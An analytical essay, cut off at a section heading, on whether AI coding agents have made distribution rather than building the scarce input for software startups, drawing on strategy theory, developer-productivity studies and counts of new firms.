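# Does AI shift the scarce input in software startups from building skill to distribution?

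## The claim and what makes an input scarce

A software startup is a young company that tries to grow fast by selling a new program or online service. Its founders have to build something that works and get people to use it and pay for it. For decades, building it took a team of engineers, many months and a lot of investors' money. Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps from an instruction in ordinary language. They have sharply reduced the effort of building, and a founder can now have a working app within days. Many founders and investors conclude that the hard part of a startup has moved from building to distribution, which means finding, persuading and signing up customers.

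Patrick Thompson founded one company before the change, which he sold in 2021, and is now building Clarify, which helps founders find customers and sell to them. In *The hardest part of starting a company now*, Thompson (2026) writes that software has never been easier to build, yet this is also "the hardest it's been to build a company". He reasons that rivals can quickly match a list of features, but becoming someone a group of buyers already listens to takes longer. He therefore counts distribution among the "few remaining moats", meaning advantages that competitors cannot easily overcome. In an earlier post, *The pre-AI founder vs. the post-AI founder*, he argued that easier building leads to more products, and that the added noise makes each one harder to notice.

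Evan Spiegel, the co-founder of Snap, makes a similar case in Lenny's Podcast's *Snapchat CEO*. Competitors cloned every major Snapchat feature, but the app still has nearly a billion monthly users. A blog essay, *When Building Gets Cheap, Distribution Becomes Destiny*, makes the fullest version of the argument. It argues that if fifty startups can build near-equivalent products within a year, none of them can earn much from the product itself, and the winner is whichever one controls the channel to buyers. The essay makes exceptions for fundamental technical breakthroughs and for fields such as healthcare and law, where private data and the judgement to use it stay scarce.

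These arguments are based on experience, not measurements, and some of the people making them have a stake in the answer. Thompson sells to founders who need customers, and Spiegel already has the audience he calls decisive.

### An older complaint

The claim also predates coding agents by a decade or more. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, wrote in *Zero to One* (2014) that "poor sales rather than bad product is the most common cause of failure". He had told a Stanford class much the same. According to the class notes, *CS183* (2012), founders think hard about team, structure and culture but neglect how the product will reach customers.

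Thiel argues that customer lifetime value has to exceed customer acquisition cost (CAC), and that for some products no selling method makes this possible. Lifetime value is the total profit a company earns from an average customer over the whole relationship, and CAC is sales and marketing spending divided by the number of new customers it won. His example is stock-tracking software for convenience stores, priced at about $1,000. Television advertising would reach mostly people who don't own a convenience store, an advertisement in a trade magazine would persuade almost nobody on its own, and the price is too low to pay for a salesperson's visit. So the shopkeepers go without good tools that already exist and would benefit them. The cost of writing the software plays no part in this example, so a coding agent would leave the shopkeepers roughly where they were.

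Thiel offers no count of failed companies to support his ranking of causes, so it is best read as an experienced investor's impression. But if he was right in 2014, there may have been little left for AI to shift. A venture investor argues the same in *So Many AI startups Get it Wrong*, writing that "shipping code was never the hard part". Spiegel also gives some support for this in his interview, where he counts only two consumer apps that broke through in fifteen years, most of which came before coding agents existed. Distribution could be hard without AI having made it relatively harder, and only a comparison over time can show whether AI has done so.

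### Cost, limit and advantage

"Distribution is the hard part now" can mean at least three things, and most people who say it switch between them. It can mean that distribution costs more than building the product. It can mean that distribution most often limits growth, so an extra dollar or hour does more good there than elsewhere. Or it can mean that distribution is the source of lasting advantage, a "moat".

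The claim about cost is almost automatically true once building gets cheap. If a startup spends $400,000 on creation (getting a product to the point where a customer could use it) and $600,000 on sales and marketing, distribution makes up 60% of the total. If coding agents cut the creation cost to $100,000, that share rises to 86%, even though selling has not become harder or more expensive.

For the question of what AI has made scarce, it is useful to define the scarce input as the one that would raise a startup's expected profit most if the startup had one more unit of it, and that rivals cannot readily buy at the same price. An input can take up a large share of costs without limiting growth. A company can spend six dollars of every seven on marketing and still gain most from fixing a product that its customers abandon after a week. Another company may need more customers above all but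 have no better way of getting them than anybody else. It would then lack a source of what economists call rent, which is profit that lasts because rivals cannot copy or buy its source.

Barney (1986), in *Strategic Factor Markets*, explains why a firm can spend heavily on a resource without gaining a lasting advantage. If the market in which firms acquire what they need to carry out a strategy works perfectly, a resource costs about as much as it will turn out to be worth, so the buyer earns only a normal return. Foss (2006), in *More on Strategic Factor Markets*, states that a firm gains an advantage only if it gets at least some of its inputs for less than their value.

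Suppose five startups sell nearly identical invoicing apps and bid for the same online advertising space. Each customer brings a lifetime profit of $300 before the cost of winning that customer. A company that pays $200 per customer makes $100, so a rival can bid $220 and still profit, and the price rises towards $300. Distribution then costs almost the whole margin, which goes to whoever sells the advertising space, and none of the five has an advantage. If one of them builds an app that customers keep for longer, so that each is worth $400, it can pay $300, outbid the others and keep $100. That $100 is rent from the better product, even though advertising is still the company's largest expense.

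Barney allowed for exceptions and traced them all to differences in what firms expect a resource to be worth. Someone who sees a channel's value before the price reflects it can buy cheaply. *The Economics of Strategic Opportunity* (Denrell, Fang and Winter, 2003) extends the idea to any resource whose price doesn't reflect its best use.

A more basic objection is that some resources have no price because nobody sells them. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, gave dealer loyalty and customer trust as examples. A company has to build these up through years of consistent behaviour. It can change its effort at once, but the stock of loyalty or trust changes only gradually. Companies that start early have an advantage, because doubling the effort for half the time achieves less than steady effort, and because existing customers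 bring in new ones by word of mouth, so a larger stock grows faster. But the stock also shrinks as people forget brands and leave the market, so a company has to keep maintaining its audience.

Together, these papers narrow the claim about advantage. It can hold for reach, meaning the number of suitable people a company can get in front of by paid or unpaid means, but only for the part that the company has built up and others cannot buy. Thompson seems to have this part in mind, since his examples are years spent working alongside the buyers, writing that they pass around, and acquaintance with the people they call for advice, and do not include an advertising budget.

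### Why cheap building might raise the value of distribution

The economic case for a shift rests on complements, inputs that are worth more when used together, so that plenty of one raises the value of the other. How strongly this works depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula makes the dependence visible:

Y = (½·B^r + ½·D^r)^(1/r), with σ = 1/(1 − r)

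Here Y is a startup's output, B the amount of building, D the amount of distribution and σ the elasticity. At first, a unit of either input costs a dollar, and the startup buys one of each, so Y = 1. Then the price of building falls to ten cents, so the dollar spent on building now buys ten units.

If σ is ½, output rises to 1.82 and can never pass 2, however much more the company builds. A further dollar now adds ten times as much output when spent on distribution as on building, whereas before the two were equal. If σ is 2, output rises to 4.33 and has no ceiling, and a further dollar adds about three times as much when spent on building as on distribution. An extra unit of distribution is worth more than before in both cases (3.3 times as much when σ is ½, about twice as much when σ is 2). But the lesser input holds output back in the way founders describe only when the elasticity is below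 1.

The answer depends heavily on whether product can substitute for distribution, and the examples are mixed. Thiel's convenience store example suggests that it can't, because improving the software doesn't get it in front of the shopkeeper. But *Zero to One* also describes products whose ordinary use recruits new users, as when someone sends a PayPal payment to a person who has no account, so building can substitute for selling. Dierickx and Cool give an example from copiers. Xerox had an extensive service network that a challenger would have struggled to match, but Canon designed a machine that needed less service, which made the network partly obsolete. The elasticity of substitution between building and distribution probably differs a lot between kinds of software, and a general statement that the two are complements obscures that difference.

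AI may make distribution cheaper too, by writing sales emails and choosing whom to send them to. The *Distribution Becomes Destiny* essay acknowledges that AI helps companies reach more people faster, but argues that AI cannot create the trust that makes customers stay.

### Who collects the profit

A rise in the value of distribution does not necessarily benefit the startup that made the new product. In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece (1986) asked why firms that innovate often earn so little from it while customers, imitators and other companies do well. He argued that the outcome depends on how easily rivals can imitate the innovation and on who owns the complementary assets, which are the other capabilities needed to sell it, such as marketing, manufacturing and after-sales support.

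Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his earlier paper, distinguishes generic assets from specialized ones. Generic assets, such as the factory equipment for making running shoes, need no tailoring to the innovation, and a firm can usually rent them from any of several suppliers. Specialized assets are tied to the innovation, take time and irreversible spending to create, and are hard to obtain by contract. If imitation is easy and a specialized asset is in fixed supply, the asset becomes a bottleneck, and its owner can extract the profit, in the extreme case all of it. Teece lists distribution among the assets that often become bottlenecks.

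Teece's main case is the CAT scanner, which the British firm EMI invented and introduced in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not supply. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment, had reputations for reliability, and could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, but the collapse of the scanner business led to EMI's takeover. Two shorter examples are closer to software. Cardiac pacemakers were easy to imitate, and success soon depended on access to specialized marketing. In 1986, makers of personal computers, accessories and programs could not afford to call on business customers themselves, so they competed for shelf space in a few retail chains. An industry participant whom Teece quotes thought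 the profit and the power lay in retail.

EMI lacked servicing and training as much as salesmanship. Its rivals were also technically strong, and in 1977 the US government began to require approval for CT scanner purchases, which severely cut the market. Still, the logic applies to software that a competitor can reproduce in a week, and it is uncomfortable for new founders. If the economic rent comes from access to customers, the companies most likely to benefit are those that had customers before coding agents arrived.

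Teece argued that complementary assets matter little until an industry has settled on a dominant design, the form of the product that everybody then copies. People who repeat the distribution claim mostly leave out this condition. Before a dominant design emerges, firms compete over the design itself, and Teece added that an innovator is more likely to arrive at the winning one when prototypes are cheap and the firm stays close to its users. Coding agents make prototypes very cheap. His framework therefore implies that the startup that learns fastest has the advantage in a category where nobody yet knows what the product should look like.

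### The rival answers

One rival answer is that skill still decides which startups succeed. In *Depth Over Breadth*, Jack Arenas, who started the companies Petal and Modern Life, agrees that attention is harder to win than ever and that buyers are "drowning in AI-generated outreach", but he argues that depth is what really matters. Before Petal raised any money, he and his co-founders spent nine months building relationships with card networks, banks and payment processors, and investors asked them questions they could not have bluffed through. Arenas rightly calls his evidence an "n of 2 experiment". His story also shows how hard it is to separate skill from distribution, because those nine months produced both knowledge and contacts.

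Others think the scarce input is judgement about what to build. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who also founds and funds companies, argued in 2025 that product management, the work of deciding what a product should do and for whom, had become the bottleneck because engineers now build so fast. Thompson partly agrees. In the same post where he says distribution got harder, he writes, "Being right about the problem matters more than ever." He advises founders to talk to a hundred potential customers, partly because those calls may lead to a better product than the one they began with. Dierickx and Cool, writing earlier about companies with extensive service networks, argued that new products often begin as customer requests, so a firm with little access to customers has a harder time developing know-how. To that extent, access to customers improves judgement about what to build, and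 a founder who lacks one will tend to lack the other.

The remaining answer is trust. Godin (2026) observes in *Building a second-wave AI business* that business buyers spend someone else's money and want above all to avoid blame, claim credit and reduce uncertainty. A startup may reach such a buyer with a better product and still lose to a familiar company that nobody will be criticised for choosing. This kind of trust is part of distribution in the broad sense, but it differs from reach because more advertising increases reach immediately and may not increase trust at all.

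### What to look for

The answers lead to different expectations about who enters the market, which products people use, what customers cost to win and whom companies hire.

| Scarce input | Entry | Usage | Cost of winning customers | Hiring and pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution, because of AI | Many more products, some from people who cannot code | Most new products reach few people; sellers with an audience do far better at equal quality | Rises, most of all for companies without an audience | Sales and marketing gain on engineering |
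| Distribution, as always | May rise or not | As unequal as before coding agents | Follows its earlier trend | Little change in the mix |
| Skill | More simple products, few additional difficult ones | People gather around the best-made products, whoever made them | Stays low for the best products, which spread by word of mouth | The best engineers keep their premium |
| Judgement | Many more products | People try new products and leave | Low per sign-up, high per customer who stays | More product managers per engineer |
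| Trust | More products, mainly where a bad purchase does little harm | Business buyers run trials, then sign with known sellers | The gap between known and unknown sellers widens | Demand grows for experienced salespeople and support staff |

Entry is the weakest of these tests, because nearly every answer is compatible with a surge in new products. A shift to distribution might not even produce one. Brian Halligan, the co-founder of HubSpot, shares the view that standing out has become very hard, and in *How to be a CEO when AI breaks all the old playbooks*, Halligan (2026) expects far fewer companies to form over the next ten years than over the last ten. Economists usually assume free entry, which means that new firms keep arriving until the expected profit of one more is zero. Under that assumption, entry could rise or fall, because cheap building attracts founders but the prospect of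 finding no customers deters them.

Usage separates the answers better, if the figures follow a cohort, meaning all the users or products that started in the same period. Retention is the share of a cohort still using or paying after a given time, and churn is the share lost per period. For example, two apps might each have 30 regular users. The first reached 1,000 suitable people, signed up 50 and kept 30 of them for three months. The second reached 20,000, signed up 1,000 and also kept 30. If each reaches another 1,000 people with the same results, the first gains 30 lasting users and the second gains one or two. The first company is short of distribution. The second has a problem with its product or chose the wrong problem to solve, although it would look more successful if judged by sign-ups.

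Average customer acquisition cost (CAC) can mislead because a company usually wins its easiest customers first. Marginal CAC, the cost of winning the next customer, is a better guide to whether distribution limits growth. Subscription companies often report a CAC ratio instead, which is sales and marketing spending per dollar of new annual recurring revenue. A general rise in either measure would fit the claims about cost and limits on growth. The key evidence for the claim about advantage would be that some companies persistently win customers for much less than others selling similar products.

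It follows from Barney's argument that hiring data can miss the scarcest input, because wages are the prices of inputs that companies can buy. A rise in salespeople's pay relative to engineers' would mean that employers want more selling done. But companies can't hire an audience or a reputation that a founder built up over ten years, so it could be the scarcest input without affecting wages.

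## How much AI tools have lowered the cost of making software

The argument that AI makes distribution the scarce input depends on software having become cheaper to build. Developers with coding agents write several times as much code as before, but the amount of software they finish and publish has grown far less. The smaller increase is the better guide to how much cheaper software has become to make, because customers pay for finished software.

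### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured both for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where programmers store and share much of the world's code. They combined public records with confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub Copilot, the site's AI assistant, and distinguished three generations of tools. Autocomplete arrived in 2022 and suggests the next lines as a developer types. Agents such as Claude Code arrived in early 2025 and write and edit whole files while the developer watches and approves. Autonomous agents followed a few months later and work on a task alone before returning a finished proposal.

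GitHub's records track software work through several stages. Developers change lines of code in files and save each set of related changes as a "commit". They then open a "pull request" to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project. From time to time, they package the project as a numbered "release" for others to use.

For a developer who has adopted all three generations of AI tools, the estimated cumulative gain is about 180% for commits, 50% for the number of projects worked on and 30% for releases. The gap between code changes and releases is widest for agents that work alongside a developer. These agents alone raise the number of lines changed by 741% and releases by 20%.

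Each cumulative figure is a sum of separate estimates. The 180%, for instance, adds gains of 36%, 109% and 34%, which the authors estimated partly on different developers in different years. Nobody followed one group through all three generations. The total for releases adds only two estimates because the authors could not isolate the effect of autonomous agents on releases.

If a developer works the same hours and produces G times as much, the labour cost of each unit falls to 1/G of what it was. A 180% gain in output therefore cuts the labour cost of a commit by 64%, but a 30% gain cuts the labour cost of a release by only 23%. In the earlier startup example, a 23% cut would lower the creation cost from $400,000 to about $308,000 instead of $100,000, and distribution would make up 66% of the total instead of 86%. This estimate is rough, since a release can be anything from a small correction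 to a new product.

### How far to trust the comparison

People often take up a new tool as they start a busy stretch of work, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who never used any of the tools in the study. That developer had opened a pull request on the same date (for some tools, in the same week) and had made a similar number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks.

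They used the partner's record from one year earlier because, by 2025, a developer who seemed not to use AI might well have been using it privately. The drawback is that anything else that made developers busier in one year than in the other counts as an effect of the tool. They divided each person's weekly activity by that person's own earlier average and compared the pairs 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

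Two checks support the method. The pairs moved in parallel before adoption, and the result for autocomplete is roughly similar in size to one from randomised experiments. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three field experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers access to autocomplete. Across 4,867 developers, completed tasks rose by 26% (standard error 10 points), compared with the 36% rise in commits on GitHub.

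A third check was less reassuring. It applied the same analysis to tools that contain no AI, to see how much of a "gain" busy spells alone could produce. Docker, which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any computer, had a clear lasting effect on commits, while GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, did not.

| Change after 21–30 weeks | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a developer | Autonomous agents | Docker (no AI) |
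|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Projects | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +12% |

Docker probably does make developers more productive, so the paper treats its effect as an upper limit on the error from busy spells. Subtracting all of that effect still leaves an 86% increase in commits when agents work alongside a developer. But it leaves only 8 points of the gain in releases, with a standard error of about 5, which is compatible with no gain. There is therefore reasonable doubt about whether agents modestly increase releases, but not about whether they greatly increase the amount of code. Docker's figures are similar to those for autocomplete, higher at some stages and lower at others.

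The averages also give every developer equal weight. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112. This matters because occasional coders gained most. With agents, the least active quarter of developers made 217% more commits, and the most active quarter made 62% more. Releases did not rise among the tenth of developers who already published them most often. A startup's full-time engineers are probably more like that last group than like the average developer.

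However, the study leaves out the people for whom building may have changed most. It excludes tools such as Replit and Lovable, which mainly serve non-developers, and covers only people who had been committing code for some time before they adopted a tool. Its release figures cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, about 2,800 of the roughly 17,000 who adopted Claude Code. Someone who could not write software in 2024 but can now has no earlier output to measure a gain against. That person may now be able to build a first version with a subscription and a few weekends of work instead of paying a developer.

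### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which developers at each stage combine the work that arrives from the stage before, x, with their own effort, e. The formula is of the same type as the earlier one for building and distribution:

y = [αx^ρ + (1−α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here y is the output of the stage, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the incoming work and the developer's effort. Now let AI multiply the incoming work by A while effort stays the same. Output becomes

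[αA^ρx^ρ + (1−α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Dividing the new output by the old gives the growth of the stage, G. If θ stands for the share αx^ρ / [αx^ρ + (1−α)e^ρ], everything else cancels:

G = [θA^ρ + (1−θ)]^(1/ρ)

The share θ has a plain meaning. When incoming work rises by 1%, the output of the stage rises by about θ%.

Autocomplete helps only with writing lines, so any gain at a later stage must have come through the stages before it. The best fit to the autocomplete figures is θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Lines of code rose by 228%, so A is 3.28 and A^−3 is about 0.028. Then 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 is 0.271, and 0.271^(−1/3) is 1.54, a 54% gain in files. Using 1.54 as the new A gives a 30% gain in commits, and repeating the calculation gives 19% for pull requests, 13% for projects and 9% for releases, compared with an observed gain in releases of 10%.

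The formula also limits how much extra code can help. As A grows without limit, A^−3 goes to zero and G approaches 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Even unlimited code would therefore raise output at the next stage by at most 59%, because somebody still has to assemble the code into files that work together, and with an elasticity this low, extra code can hardly replace that effort. Over all five steps, unlimited code would raise releases by about 9.5%, compared with 9.1% for autocomplete. If the model is right, the tools of 2022 had already achieved nearly all the increase in releases that writing code faster could bring.

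A tool raises releases more if it helps later in the process. By the same formula, raising pull requests by 50% would raise releases by 18%, about twice what unlimited code could achieve. If agents helped only with writing lines, their 741% gain in lines should have produced 58% more files and 9% more releases, but the observed gains were 187% and 20%. Agents therefore seem to help at later stages too, as the authors conclude. The authors expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as the tools take over more of the process.

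The model deserves some suspicion, though. It has two parameters fitted to five numbers, so its close match for releases does not test it. The fit also relies on the autocomplete figures, and the figures for Docker, which involves no AI, are nearly the same. And the formula holds human effort at each later stage fixed, which the paper calls a significant simplification. A founder who saves ten hours of typing can spend them on testing. The fitted value of 0.25 therefore describes how developers on GitHub worked with these tools, and it may not hold for future ones.

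The paper also describes code and the people who turn it into a product as complements, but both are part of building software. It does not estimate how well building can replace distribution. If code is plentiful but the effort to check it is not, the scarcer input may now be a different engineering skill, which would support the view that skill is still the deciding factor.

### What companies got from agents

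Public GitHub projects vary widely, and many have no customers. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) instead studied 718 companies, using data from January 2021 to March 2026 from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. They compared companies that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or not at all, assuming that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took.

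After companies adopted agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and opened 23% more pull requests. These gains are smaller than those on GitHub, probably because the averages include employees who didn't use the tools.

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed "issues", the tickets that describe a piece of work and that teams close once the result is live. They found no statistically significant increase and could rule out one larger than 12%. Larger tickets could have hidden a gain, but a machine-learning estimate of how long each ticket would take showed no change. With the same staff, even a 12% increase would have lowered a company's cost per finished piece of work by only about 11%.

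According to the records, the extra code was held up in review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. So some of the effort saved in writing code went into checking it, and the code itself may have been worse when it was submitted.

Startups don't pass code through legal approval and a queue of reviewers. Two founders can publish code the afternoon they write it, so their costs may have fallen further than these averages. But without review, their customers find the mistakes.

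### From a slowdown to day-long tasks

Agents have improved so quickly that the studies above partly describe older tools, since their data end in early 2026. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the gain in commits among the earliest adopters of Claude Code was fairly steady through the summer and autumn of 2025, then jumped after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November.

The change is clearest in the work of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. People still cite the result as though it applied to current tools.

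METR began a second trial that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trust the method. Ten developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took about 4% less. METR (2026) gives wide ranges for both estimates, from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

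The larger problem was that some developers and tasks were left out of the trial. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him two hours with AI and twenty without it. Lower pay than in the first trial probably also put people off. The true saving was therefore probably larger than the estimates, but the trial cannot show by how much.

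Technical workers gave higher figures when asked directly. In a survey by METR (2026), they estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup.

Another measure is a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes about half the time, measured in hours of work for a human expert. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The twelve-hour estimate has a range of 5 to 66 hours because the test has few tasks that long.

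The tools have since improved further. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in late November, participants tried to speed up a program for training AI models. Those using Fable 5, a newer model, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor now produces what would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The time estimates came from three AI models, and OpenAI's engineers are not typical users, but a founder can buy much the same tools.

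AI has improved more at some kinds of work than at others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check, and were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful. A computer can check much of the work of programming, but deciding what a product should do takes judgement.

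### The work that stays expensive

How much time an agent saves depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a task would take a developer twelve hours by hand, and an agent gets it right half the time. If the developer needs two hours to check each attempt, a success takes two attempts on average, or four hours, which is a third of the time by hand. If each check takes more than six hours, writing the code by hand is faster. A more capable agent raises this threshold because fewer attempts fail, but each check still takes as long.

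Code review may also come to take less work. Irene Ng's *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* reports that developers at the company who used AI to review code had 39% fewer changes requested and 20% fewer bugs, and got through about twice as many pull requests. Jellyfish has a commercial interest in such findings, and the doubling is less impressive than it looks because the users' pull requests were also 82% smaller than those of non-users. Twice as many at 18% of the size would amount to about a third as much code. Demirer, in an article from MIT Sloan, expects AI to clear later bottlenecks too, as long as they don't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. That exception covers a lot of review, because reviewers often have to know why a colleague wrote older code the way they did.

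Agents also write and run tests readily, and Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, argues that tests are turning from a final inspection into feedback that an agent uses to decide what to do next. But a test checks a program against somebody's idea of what it should do, so an agent that has misunderstood how refunds work can write the wrong code and a test that the code passes. The expensive part is then stating exactly what the software must do, which requires knowing the customer's business. Google Cloud reports that after agents sped up its development, the constraint moved to the people who review, test and integrate the agents' output.

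The evidence on security is alarming but rather weak. A blog essay from October 2026, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, cites two common figures. Veracode tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks and found that 45% of the code contained a flaw from a standard list of serious web vulnerabilities. Black Duck's 2026 report found an average of 581 known vulnerabilities per codebase, up from 280 a year earlier. Both companies sell tools for finding such flaws. Veracode's average combines strong and weak models, so it is a poor guide to what the best agents write now. Black Duck's count would also rise if companies used more outside code or if researchers discovered more flaws in old code.

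A startup still has reason to worry about security even if agents write safer code than people do, because an attacker needs only one vulnerability and more code gives them more places to look. Founders without engineering experience are also the least likely to notice that their app lets any user read every other user's records, since the flaw doesn't show up in a demonstration.

Upkeep may be the largest of these costs, and it takes the longest to appear. Dividing the gain in lines of code by the gain in releases suggests that developers using agents change roughly seven times as much code per release as they did before. This ratio is rough because the two figures come from different sets of developers, and some of the changes are rewriting and deletion. But someone has to understand the code that remains whenever a customer asks for a change. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 study of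 open-source projects by He and colleagues, which found that Cursor, an AI code editor, increased speed in the short term and complexity in the long term. A startup that measured the cost of making its software at launch would miss the cost of upkeep. That cost would fall if agents learned to simplify old code as fast as they add to it, which they may.

### Where building is still the main obstacle

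A prototype can look identical to a product on screen, but it only has to work once, for its maker, with tidy data. A product has to handle strangers who enter invalid data, lose their connection halfway through a payment and expect their files to be there next year. Schieferdecker lists goals of software engineering beyond working code, including reliability, security and ease of maintenance, none of which a prototype needs.

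An app can work well in a demonstration and still be far from a finished product. Suppose it has twenty functions, each with an independent 95% chance of working in every situation a customer might create. There is an 86% chance that any given three have no faults, so a demonstration of those three will almost certainly go well. The chance that all twenty have no faults is only 36%. Raising each function to 99% increases that chance to 82%, and most of the work of making a product goes into this improvement, which isn't visible in a demonstration.

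How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does and how soon someone notices it. If an app for planning dinner parties loses a guest list, the host complains and the founder fixes it that evening. For software like this, and for simple browser add-ons, internal dashboards and booking pages, the prototype is most of the product. A few years ago, building such software was an obstacle for founders who could not program, but that obstacle has largely gone. The "working app within days" that founders describe is usually of this kind. Demirer and colleagues' app store figures, which show that the number of new apps multiplied without a similar rise in their total use, also come mostly from this kind of software.

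A database is at the other extreme, because it can corrupt records for months before anybody notices. According to *Agents, Code Reviews, and the Bottleneck Shift, Oh My!*, the database RavenDB has about 18 years of code and a core team of a few dozen full-time developers who care a great deal about correctness. Most of its teams now use coding agents. A newcomer with the same agents could write a database quickly, but would need far longer to find the failures that appear only under heavy load or after a power cut. The same is true of software that moves money, controls machines or handles medical records.

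Other products are hard to build because the necessary knowledge is not in any public code. Petal's founders, for example, learned things from card networks and banks that an agent could not have read anywhere. Products that depend on an unsolved technical problem are harder to classify. If a computer can check the answer, as with a faster way to compress video, agents may soon solve the problem. If only an expert can judge the answer, as with software that recommends a treatment, the founder still needs the expert, and testing may take years.

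Many startups combine the two kinds. An invoicing app is easy to build until it has to calculate sales tax correctly in thirty countries. Its founders then need people who know tax law and will notice when it changes. A rival can copy the app's screens in a week, but would need much longer to reproduce its tax calculations and build a record of accuracy.

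## Who starts software companies when building is cheaper

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more companies have formed in industries where AI can do much of the work, and they tend to start with fewer people. But technical skill has not clearly become less important for founders, and in the United States, founders in these industries have become more technical. The main counts of new firms in the United States and China stop in 2024, before coding agents spread, so they reflect the effect of chatbots on starting a company. Agents may have a larger effect.

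### Five counts of new companies

The main studies all compare industries, places or companies that were more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, but they measure exposure differently. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) measures a US industry's exposure by how often people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for the tasks its workers do. *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, uses a score for how much AI can help with the early work of starting a business. Language models produced the score from handbooks and case studies, and a survey of 582 new US entrepreneurs served as a check. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) uses an existing index of each occupation's exposure.

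*AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared neighbourhoods of about five square kilometres within Chinese cities. It counted a neighbourhood as exposed if an inventor or company there had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019, assuming that people who already know AI are the first to use it in a business. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rated existing US startups by the share of their staff's tasks that AI could do.

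| Study | Data | Comparison | Result after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bena and colleagues | New single-site US firms, 2020–2024 | Industries above and below median exposure | Over 20% more new firms |
| *When AI Meets Entrepreneurship* | New firms by industry | Industries where AI helps founders more or less | Over 10% more new firms |
| Cai and colleagues | 12.8 million Chinese registrations, 2021–2024 | Neighbourhoods of one city with and without AI patents | Five more new firms per neighbourhood each quarter |
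| Gupta and colleagues | 94,789 US startups that began in 2018–2021, plus later entrants | More and less exposed startups and markets | 8% fewer employees if fully exposed; 6% more new startups |
| Gallacher | US business applications to March 2026 | 19 broad sectors, by exposure | Faster growth in exposed sectors, mostly since 2024 |

### How the comparison works

These studies rely on a method called difference-in-differences. Comparing the number of new firms before and after ChatGPT would credit AI with everything else that changed, including the recovery from the pandemic. Comparing software with mining in 2024 would credit AI with differences that had existed for decades. The method compares the change in one group with the change in the other. For new firms in an industry, a simple version is:

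log(N_it) = a_i + d_t + β·(Exposed_i × Post_t) + e_it

Here N_it is the number of new firms in industry i in year t. a_i captures whatever is constant about an industry, d_t captures whatever affects all industries in a given year, and e_it is what remains unexplained. Exposed_i is 1 for industries with above-median exposure and 0 for the others, Post_t is 1 after ChatGPT's release and 0 before it, and β is the effect.

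Suppose the number of new firms a year rises from 100 to 138 in exposed industries and from 100 to 115 in the others. The method assumes that without AI the exposed industries would also have reached 115. AI's effect is then 138/115 = 1.2, or 20% more firms, and β is log 1.2, about 0.18.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without AI, but Bena and colleagues found that the two groups moved together until the gap opened in late 2022. Their estimates held up when they left out 2020 and allowed industries where many firms had closed in the pandemic to follow their own trend.

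### What could mislead it

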